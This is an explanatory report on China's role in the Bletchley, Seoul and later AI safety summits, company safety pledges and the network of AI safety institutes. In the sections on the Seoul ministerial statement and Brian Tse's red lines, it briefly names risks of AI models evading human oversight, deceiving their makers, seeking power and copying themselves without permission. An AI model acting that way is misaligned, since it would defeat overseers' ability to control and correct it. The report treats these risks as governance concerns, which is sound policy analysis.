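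### Where Wu was on the second day

Wu did not appear in public on Thursday 2 November. The programme for that day had Sunak gathering a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met "international counterparts". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed those due at Sunak's first session. They included the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. China was not among them. The British government called the group "like-minded".

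Wu was also absent from the official handshakes and from that day's group photograph. A different group photograph, of Donelan with other ministers, was taken the day before. Some reporters concluded that he had left. Quartz reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that China "did not attend the second day".

The Chinese science ministry contradicted this on Friday, telling reporters that Wu had been present on Thursday. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* described the event he attended as a top-level ministerial meeting. When reporters asked why he had not been seen, the ministry referred them to the British organisers. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries' participation.

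Wu was probably in Donelan's meeting rather than Sunak's, though this remains a little unclear. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, placed him at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings", which sounds like Sunak's group. But a journalist at Sunak's closing press conference said that China had not been invited to Sunak's session, and Sunak did not correct this. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, likewise wrote that Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks. If Wu was with Donelan, he probably heard ministers discuss deepfakes in elections and the next steps for a scientific report, two subjects in the UK government's summary of that day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

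Oliver Dowden had offered an explanation on Wednesday, before anyone noticed Wu's absence, when he told Bloomberg TV that there were "some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together", which it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters mentioned two other possible reasons. Wu was junior to the leaders who came on Thursday, and Britain may have wanted to show unity around an agreement that China did not back. Wu's rank could explain why he was missing from the photograph, but not why Britain would not confirm that he was in the building. Dowden's account fits the evidence best, because ministers had been describing separate sessions for like-minded countries since September.

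The journalist had asked Sunak why, if China was not welcome in his session, people should trust it to comply with what it had signed. Sunak called this a "glass half-empty take", according to the Guardian's live blog, *Sunak urges workers to view AI as 'co-pilot'*. He said that China had come and had signed, and that a serious conversation had to include the leading AI nations, but he did not explain the exclusion. In his closing statement, he recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said it would never agree to anything, and added, "Both were wrong" (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). China did agree to the Declaration, but the main agreement on testing came from the session held without it.

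### The testing plan

Sunak complained that until then only the companies making new AI models had tested whether they were safe. Under the plan of 2 November, governments would share this work. Each would ensure that outside evaluators tested the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. The participating governments also planned to lend one another staff, develop common methods and eventually agree on common standards. According to the text the UK government published, they intend to share results, where safe, with "other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed".

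Ten companies took part, all American or American-owned except France's Mistral. Alibaba and Tencent were not among them, although both had been on the summit's guest list. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes the plan as a deal between a "western subset" of the governments and American technology companies. That description is roughly right about the companies but not about the governments, which included Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

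The loss of test results may not have mattered much to China. If Matt Clifford was right that Western AI companies had no customers there, China would hardly have qualified as a country where the models "will be deployed". Being absent while others worked out the methods was more serious. Wu had asked on Wednesday for a system of testing by level of risk, and the next day other governments began to build one without China. People who design the first tests decide which capabilities count as dangerous and how to measure them, and their choices may become the standards everyone else has to meet.

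China was probably never asked to agree to the testing proposal. In September, Jeremy Hunt had already ruled China out of the testing session, and Sunak described the participants as "like-minded governments". However, Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry would not say why China "did not agree to the proposal", which implies that China was asked. If it wasn't, its absence doesn't show whether it objects to governments testing models before release.

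China was one of eighteen countries listed in the Declaration but missing from the testing plan. India and Brazil were also missing, as were Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands, although those three had some connection to the plan through the EU. Most of the eighteen had no leading AI developer to test. China did, so politics is a better explanation for its absence than a lack of developers. Nine days later, its ambassador in London restated Beijing's opposition to "exclusive groups" without mentioning the plan (Zheng (2023), in *We will work with global community on AI*).

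### China's place on the International AI Safety Report

Also on the second day, all the countries at Bletchley Park, including China, agreed to support an independent report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries, as the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) records. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Sunak said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, and that every country had promised to nominate experts.

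These nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, they advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home. Seats were open to the 30 nations invited to the 2023 summit, and to the UN, the EU and the OECD. Australia, a close British ally and a participant in the testing plan, was still "awaiting nomination" in July 2025.

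China has kept its place on the panel. The second edition of the report was released on 3 February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit, and IISD's summary of it, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists China among the panel's member countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) credits 92 people, including Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

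A seat on the panel commits a government to very little. Panel members gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio's report, and the panel endorses no policy. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, so a Chinese nominee could comment on a passage about loss of control but could not veto it. China's government does not have to accept the report's conclusions.

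Even so, the panel has given China a continuing role in work that began at Bletchley Park. The role also brings China close to the testing arrangement it was kept out of, because the report's secretariat is inside the UK AI Security Institute. Britain founded the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 as its contribution to the testing plan.

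## Seoul, 2024: present in the room, absent from the statement

The next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, again had separate sessions for a small group of leaders and a larger group of ministers. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link on the first evening. The next day, Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan chaired an in-person meeting of ministers and officials at a research institute in Seoul. China took part only on the second day. The South Korean foreign ministry also held an AI Global Forum at the same location that day, and *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that mostly the same people attended both events.

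The two days produced three government texts, which are easy to mix up.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, an annex to the Declaration | 21 May | The same leaders | Not invited to the session |
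| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not join |

### The leaders' session and its Declaration

The organisers invited the leaders of the G7, Australia and Singapore and the heads of several international organisations to the video session, but did not invite China, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). An Associated Press report, carried by Michigan Public as *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), said only that China "doesn't plan to participate", which makes its absence sound like Beijing's choice.

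The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* quotes a South Korean presidential official explaining China's exclusion by saying that the invitation was "discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley Park. China had attended that summit, so the official presumably meant Sunak's small session on the second day, which China did not join. CSIS likewise found that Seoul followed the British invitation list. Seoul therefore kept a limit on China's participation that Britain had set in 2023 after a long domestic argument, and did so with hardly any public discussion.

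The Declaration reads like a text for a group of allies. Its fifth paragraph calls for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". It supports the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and welcomes the OECD's AI principles. China belongs to neither body. The Declaration also mentions the UN several times and promises to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in talks about AI governance.

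China had accepted a mention of human rights at Bletchley Park, but a promise to promote democratic values would have been much harder for it to sign, and nobody asked it to. The promise also can't explain China's absence from the ministers' text, which does not mention democratic values.

Part of the confusion between the texts comes from their titles. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has a subtitle limiting it to "participants attending the Leaders' Session". Three days later the Australian government published the same text as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the AI Seoul Summit, so anyone who read only the Australian title would think China had signed.

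The annex concerns AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. The leaders said the institutes might cooperate by sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring accidents, and building tests and data sets together. They described this cooperation as based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and wanted "appropriate research security practices", which usually means guarding against theft or leaks. They aimed to form an international network "among key partners". The leaders did not name these partners, but the annex refers to the Bletchley testing plan, which China was not part of either. The network formed later that year without a Chinese member.

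### Who came for China

Two days before the ministers met, The Korea Times reported that Beijing had confirmed it would send a "ranking official". The official's name and ministry are missing from the British and Japanese records of the meeting and from the South Korean press reports. Reporters could quote Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley Park, but there is no comparable record of what the Chinese government said in Seoul.

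China attended the summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists it among twenty participating governments. A shorter list in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also includes it. The British list has three Chinese organisations as well: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent. It does not include Alibaba, which was a guest at Bletchley Park. It also omits Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, although the company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company pledges, the day before.

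The ministers held two sessions. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), participants in the first would present the work of their safety institutes and discuss the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which China had agreed to support at Bletchley Park. The other session covered energy, jobs and misinformation. In a note to editors afterwards, British officials wrote that China had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". The Chinese delegate was therefore in a meeting about testing frontier models, the subject Britain had kept China away from six months earlier. This gave China more access than before, though hearing institutes describe their work is much less than taking part in it.

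### What the ministers agreed

The main new idea in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a threshold for severe risk. At Bletchley Park, governments had said that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm. In Seoul, they began to ask how to tell when a particular model had become that dangerous. The method is roughly for governments and experts to identify a capability that could cause severe harm, work out how to measure it, and set a level above which the risk counts as severe "without appropriate mitigations". A model could exceed that level and still be acceptable if its safeguards were good enough.

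The statement describes two such capabilities. One is giving meaningful help to "non-state actors", such as terrorists, who want to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight. A model might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. This is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which referred only to "unintended issues of control". The ministers recognised that a model's "propensity" to evade oversight matters as well as its ability. They also listed other factors assessors might weigh, including how well safeguards withstand attack and how many people a model reaches.

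The statement sets no risk threshold. A UK government press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' own wording is weaker. They "acknowledge" a role in identifying thresholds and plan to work on them "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit, so a government could sign and then produce nothing without breaking its commitment.

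Ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models that were developed in their countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to share good practice and test data "as appropriate", and to write testing guidelines together. This was a weaker version of the plan that ten countries and the EU had backed at Bletchley Park, offered to a much larger group.

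State testing before release was already routine in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that developers of public chatbots had to register them and first give the internet regulator access to each model so that it could verify the model's performance. In 2024, 238 systems went through this process. The tests focused on domestic concerns such as forbidden content, but Beijing also recognized the dangers in the Seoul text. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued four months later, covered biological misuse and loss of control.

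China had no national AI safety institute in May 2024, but it did not need one to sign the statement. The text allows governments to work through "other relevant institutions", and South Korea, the host, had not yet opened its own institute.

China should have been fairly comfortable with the rest of the statement. It says that the benefits of AI should be "shared equitably", encourages developing countries to take part in discussions, and calls for testing methods that respect cultural and linguistic differences. Beijing might have disliked some passages, including two references to human rights and one to "our shared values". Like the Bletchley Declaration, the statement does not include the equal right to develop AI that Wu had asked for.

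### The reports that China signed

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* gives a different account. It says the hosts invited Chinese representatives and companies to both Wednesday meetings, and that these guests "signed ministerial and business statements" there.

The foundation is wrong about the ministerial statement, which begins by naming the countries whose ministers agreed to it and does not list China among them. The British press release and the Japanese ministry's record list the same 27 countries and the EU. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, wrote the same day that China had been involved in the talks but "did not sign the statement". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was at the meetings "but is not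 part of the agreements".

The number of signatories may have caused the mistake. South Korean coverage, such as The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, reported 28 countries, which is right only if the EU counts as one. The Bletchley Declaration also had 28 countries, including China. The foundation uses the figure 28 for both summits and may have assumed that the lists matched, though this is a guess.

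The claim about business statements is harder to verify. Fourteen companies signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge on the Wednesday. *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024), a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat, names Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and mentions six Korean companies. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) adds IBM. Neither names a Chinese company. Zhipu, a Chinese company, had signed a different pledge in Seoul the day before, but its signature bound only Zhipu.

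The two British lists show that China was the only one of the twenty governments listed as participants that did not join the ministerial statement. Eight governments not listed as participants did join, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico, so a country evidently did not need to attend to sign. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Seoul statement, but they were not listed as participants.

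In September 2024, Seoul hosted another summit whose text China did not sign, this one on military AI. It has no connection with the summit series, but searches for one Seoul summit tend to turn up the other. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is about the military summit.

### No official reason

None of the three governments gave a public reason for the missing signature. Britain came closest to mentioning it. In a note at the end of its press release, it said that China took part in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and "top companies", and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The note directly follows the list of signatories and the risks they had recognised, so Britain clearly expected someone to ask about China.

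South Korean minister Lee credited the signatories, "27 nations and the EU", with establishing safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and told Reuters that cooperation "is not an option, it is a necessity". He did not mention China in either statement. But the president's office said that continued engagement could lead to Chinese leaders taking part in later summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation.

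Chinese state media covered the summit as a success for others. In *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, Yang (2024) reported in China Daily that "dozens of countries and companies" had made new commitments. An earlier China Daily report (2024) noted that the sixteen companies making safety pledges came from several parts of the world, including China. No explanation from Beijing for its decision not to join the statement has come to light.

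A quarrel with South Korea, the host, is unlikely to explain China's absence from the statement. The day after the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Premier Li Qiang would be in Seoul that weekend for talks with South Korea and Japan (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 23, 2024*, 2024). Outsiders have only the text and the circumstances to go on, so they don't know whether Chinese officials asked for changes to the draft, or when they decided not to join the statement. Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, used the headline *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

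### Brian Tse's red lines

The fullest record of what a Chinese participant said in the ministers' meeting comes from outside government. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, spoke during the session on safety, and Concordia AI published his remarks. It was one of ten organisations from universities and civil society that the hosts invited, two of which were Chinese. Bletchley Park had 46 such groups, and Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, also remarked on how few came to Seoul. The smaller number gave each group more prominence.

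The interim scientific report had concluded that general-purpose AI might turn out very well or very badly, even in the near future. Tse said that because the outcome was uncertain and the stakes were so high, governments should take precautions before they had proof, and should agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community might find intolerable.

He pointed to two sources for the content of those lines: the Bletchley Declaration and a recent meeting in Beijing, where Yoshua Bengio and other scientists from China and the West had agreed on five. An AI system should not copy itself autonomously, seek power, help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive its makers. The statement that the ministers adopted that day also includes deception, self-copying and help with weapons, though it names only chemical and biological weapons. He also wanted the scientific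 report to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology.

Red lines are of little use unless someone can tell when a model is getting close to one, so Tse proposed continuous testing for early warning signs. The testers would need to form "an international network covering the key hubs of frontier AI development". The evening before, the leaders had agreed to build a network among "key partners", but Tse's network could not work without China, because a model might cross a red line there as easily as in California. To show that China had something to contribute, he told the ministers that at least one major think tank linked to its government and two state-funded laboratories already tested models for cybersecurity threats and for ways round their safeguards. Several academic groups were studying whether models could act autonomously or help with dangerous science.

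Tse also asked what would happen after a bad result, which the ministerial statement barely addresses. He suggested agreeing on responses in advance. If a model crossed a threshold, governments could require more safety research, further assurances and human oversight until its developer had shown it to be safe. Countries in the Global South would get extra help to prepare.

Tse runs Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise, and did not speak for the Chinese government, so his support for red lines does not establish the official view. Concordia AI's review of 2024 covers China's AI diplomacy at Davos, the G20, the UN and the Shanghai conference, but mentions Seoul only for the pledge that Zhipu signed.

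## What Chinese AI companies promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised more in Seoul than its government did. On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers met, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Samsung, France's Mistral and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

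### The Seoul commitments step by step

The pledge is voluntary and has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The first four set out a procedure for frontier models.

1. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close each model comes.
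3. It explains which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back down.

In the other paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, and tell the public how the work is going, though they can withhold details that would increase risk or give away trade secrets. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and procedures before the French summit in February 2025. This promise is the easiest to check because outsiders can see whether the document exists.

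The pledge gives a role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should take that government's advice on thresholds "as appropriate", and their thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that government has joined. Zhipu's home government is China's, so Beijing could advise on its thresholds. China had not joined the Seoul statement, so Zhipu had no duty to follow any thresholds that ministers might later work out under it.

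The pledge covers only frontier models, which it defines much as the Bletchley Declaration does, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualify. Zhipu does not seem to have made this argument.

### Why Zhipu signed

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. By early 2025 Zhipu ranked third in China among companies selling language models to businesses, as Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025).

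Zhipu was able to sign because the organisers sought out Chinese companies. Singer reports that they approached several before the summit, knowing the pledge would be worth less without China. The others presumably declined or ran out of time, but their reasons are not public.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". This is weak evidence of his motives, because people say such things in press releases. His later decision to sign an October 2025 open letter is better evidence. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The Future of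 Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, grades nine large developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and reports that nobody in the leadership of the other eight signed.

Zhipu may have signed to improve its reputation with foreign customers, or because it thought the pledge too loose to constrain it much. It is not known whether the company asked officials for permission. Beijing probably didn't mind, because seven months later a think tank under one of its ministries promoted a similar pledge, and Zhipu was among the first to sign. The company pledge also leaves out the references to human rights and "shared values" that Beijing may have disliked in the ministers' statement, so Zhipu's signature did not contradict its government's decision the next day.

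Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory for less than nine months. The log on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic, which brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle images and sound, while 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source models. People still often describe Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory because the original press release lists sixteen names and Singer's widely cited article appeared ten days before the list changed.

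MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the Paris summit opened. Frameworks were due by the opening, so the two companies could hardly have written one in time unless they had already started.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

By then all three companies had also signed a Chinese pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which seventeen companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. The pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called it the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

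The signatories include most of the large Chinese developers missing from the Seoul pledge, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Two state-owned telephone companies also signed. The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) translates some registered company names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Moonshot AI, which later made Kimi K3, signed neither the Seoul pledge nor this one.

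Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. The two overlap on testing and openness but differ on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Assign roles and resources | Appoint a leader for safety and a specialist team |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Have experts attack the model before each release or update; test its reliability in fields such as health care, finance and law |
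| Limits on risk | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Follow a procedure set in advance; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | No provision |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Information on safety measures and each model's limitations; no framework and no date |
| Data and equipment | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders | Encrypt data, guard against tampering with training data, run regular penetration tests |
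| Open-source release | No provision | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese pledge covers data and infrastructure in more detail than the Seoul text. Its line on open-source release also fills a gap in that text, which matters because companies cannot recall a model once anyone can download it.

The Chinese text is much weaker on limits, though. A threshold in the Seoul commitments is an upper limit, and a company has to be able to tell whether a model has exceeded it. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" baselines means something closer to baselines that suit practical needs. Each company sets its own baselines and has no duty to explain them, measure against them or stop if a model falls short. When the Future of Life Institute compared how developers turn their risk tolerance into measurable limits, it entered "Not Applicable" for the companies relying on the Chinese pledge.

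The Chinese commitments are close to Seoul's on most points in the table, but they differ on the clause about stopping, which made the Seoul pledge unusual. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* misses this difference when it describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those of Seoul.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show its crackdown on technology companies was over. This is plausible but unproven. Concordia AI reports that CAICT pointed signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models for describing how they evaluate risk, so ignorance of those frameworks can't explain the absence of red lines.

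The ministry's backing may still give the Chinese pledge more practical effect than its wording suggests. Working groups in the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the pledge could turn into law, although the law might also lack thresholds.

### Who published a safety framework

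None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, none of them Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, the three from China and five others, had not published a framework. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral, Inflection AI and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute among the non-Chinese signatories without one.

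In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress". A year later it told the institute that it had no official framework "published (yet)". The second answer agrees with METR's lists and is almost certainly correct. In 2025 Zhipu may have been counting the Chinese pledge or an internal document as a framework.

Zhipu's other answers changed too. In 2025 it declined to describe its safety research staff, and in 2026 it reported a team of more than ten people working on the immediate safety of its products. In 2025 it also said it trained its model on dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics to see how harmful the model could become. In 2026 it mentioned only deception and autonomy. The two surveys concern different models, so the changes may reflect a shift in priorities, but they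 do not look like steady progress towards a framework.

In both years Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Zhipu has not published the threshold, which weakens the policy because outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a notice.

The US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, a few weeks before the framework was due, alleging that the company helped China's military. Zhipu denies military ties. The blacklisting could have made Zhipu less willing to keep a pledge that Western governments had organised, but Zhipu did not withdraw from it, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which were not blacklisted then, also published nothing. The three companies more likely had a common reason. They may have seen little benefit in publishing, or been reluctant to announce red lines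 that their own regulator had not set.

### What the ratings measure

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng from Beijing, graded the companies. They found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, but thought its grade, like Alibaba's, was due more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own initiative. One expert called Z.ai's deference to government on the gravest risks "complete passivity". The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

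Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The grades rest mostly on public documents, so a company that publishes little will score badly even if its engineers are careful. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving the graders a summary of Chinese rules. It can't verify what companies report about themselves, and several of Z.ai's better marks depend on its own answers.

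xAI and Mistral, two non-Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul, also got an F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came near a red line. Critics could identify these retreats only because the companies had put their promises in writing, and Zhipu has given outsiders much less to hold it to.

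### What the Chinese industry body collected

CAICT followed up on the December pledge by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which data sets they used for testing. In July it launched a website with short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. Readers can learn what Chinese developers in general say they do, but can't check whether a particular company, such as DeepSeek, does it.

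Five more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the equipment maker ZTE and two cybersecurity firms, none of them a leading developer of large models.

CAICT and its partners also revised the text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, adding a promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety. The new version asks companies to guard against the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which Concordia AI saw as a slight shift towards frontier risks. But it adds no thresholds and drops the original's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the closest the pledge had come to mentioning loss of control. In an announcement republished by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), CAICT said it would push companies to carry out the pledge through disclosure and testing. A year later, the Future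 of Life Institute still cited the July 2025 text as the latest version.

China has a framework of the kind the Seoul signatories promised, but none of them wrote it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. The laboratory tested 18 models against them and has continued the work, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could adopt these red lines as they stand, so a lack of local expertise is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework.

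### No Chinese names in New Delhi

Companies made another set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *Fortune* described the participants as Indian companies and global frontier developers. *The Big Picture*, published by the American consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and India's Sarvam AI, but no Chinese company. The list may be incomplete, so a Chinese company could have signed, though reporters would probably have noticed. The signatories agreed to improve how they measure the economic use of AI and how they test models in different languages and cultures, but neither promise involves a threshold for severe risk.

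## China and the network of AI safety institutes

Company promises are hard to check unless outsiders can test the models. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to do this, and other countries followed. These AI safety institutes gave the summit series permanent bodies, which it otherwise lacked, and their staff could keep working together between summits. At the same summit, China agreed to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, but when the institutes formed their own network a year later, it had no Chinese member.

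### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The British institute set the pattern for later ones. It has a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and does its own safety research. But Canada, France and India each spread the work over several existing organisations. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

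The leaders' text from Seoul, which China had no part in, called for a network of AI safety institutes. The US Commerce Department held the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China had no seat, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

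### Why China was missing

The full reasons for China's absence are not public, and observers at the time had several theories. The simplest was that China had no institute to invite. Several Chinese organisations did similar work, but none represented the country. DigiChina thought this was at least part of the reason, and reported speculation that officials had held off announcing an institute because it would be embarrassing if the network's members then didn't invite it.

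This theory doesn't fit the membership list well. France was a founding member two months before it announced its institute. India announced one in the same month as France and was still not a member in 2026, though it may never have asked to join. So an institute was apparently neither required for membership nor enough to guarantee it.

Another theory is that China was left out for security reasons. Singer and colleagues found American policymakers sceptical of technical cooperation with China, partly because it might improve Chinese capabilities that also have military uses. They were writing in 2025, but Matt Clifford had already given British MPs a similar reason for keeping China out of the testing session at Bletchley Park. The United States hosted the San Francisco meeting and was the network's first chair, so its doubts would have carried weight.

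The organisers may also have simply started from the Seoul leaders' text, which nine of the ten founding members had agreed to. The exception was Kenya, which had joined the ministers' statement the next day. Since the organisers were willing to add a country from outside the leaders' session but did not add China, they most likely chose their partners deliberately. However, China had also stayed out of the ministers' statement, which gave them an easy reason to exclude it. It is not known whether Beijing asked to join.

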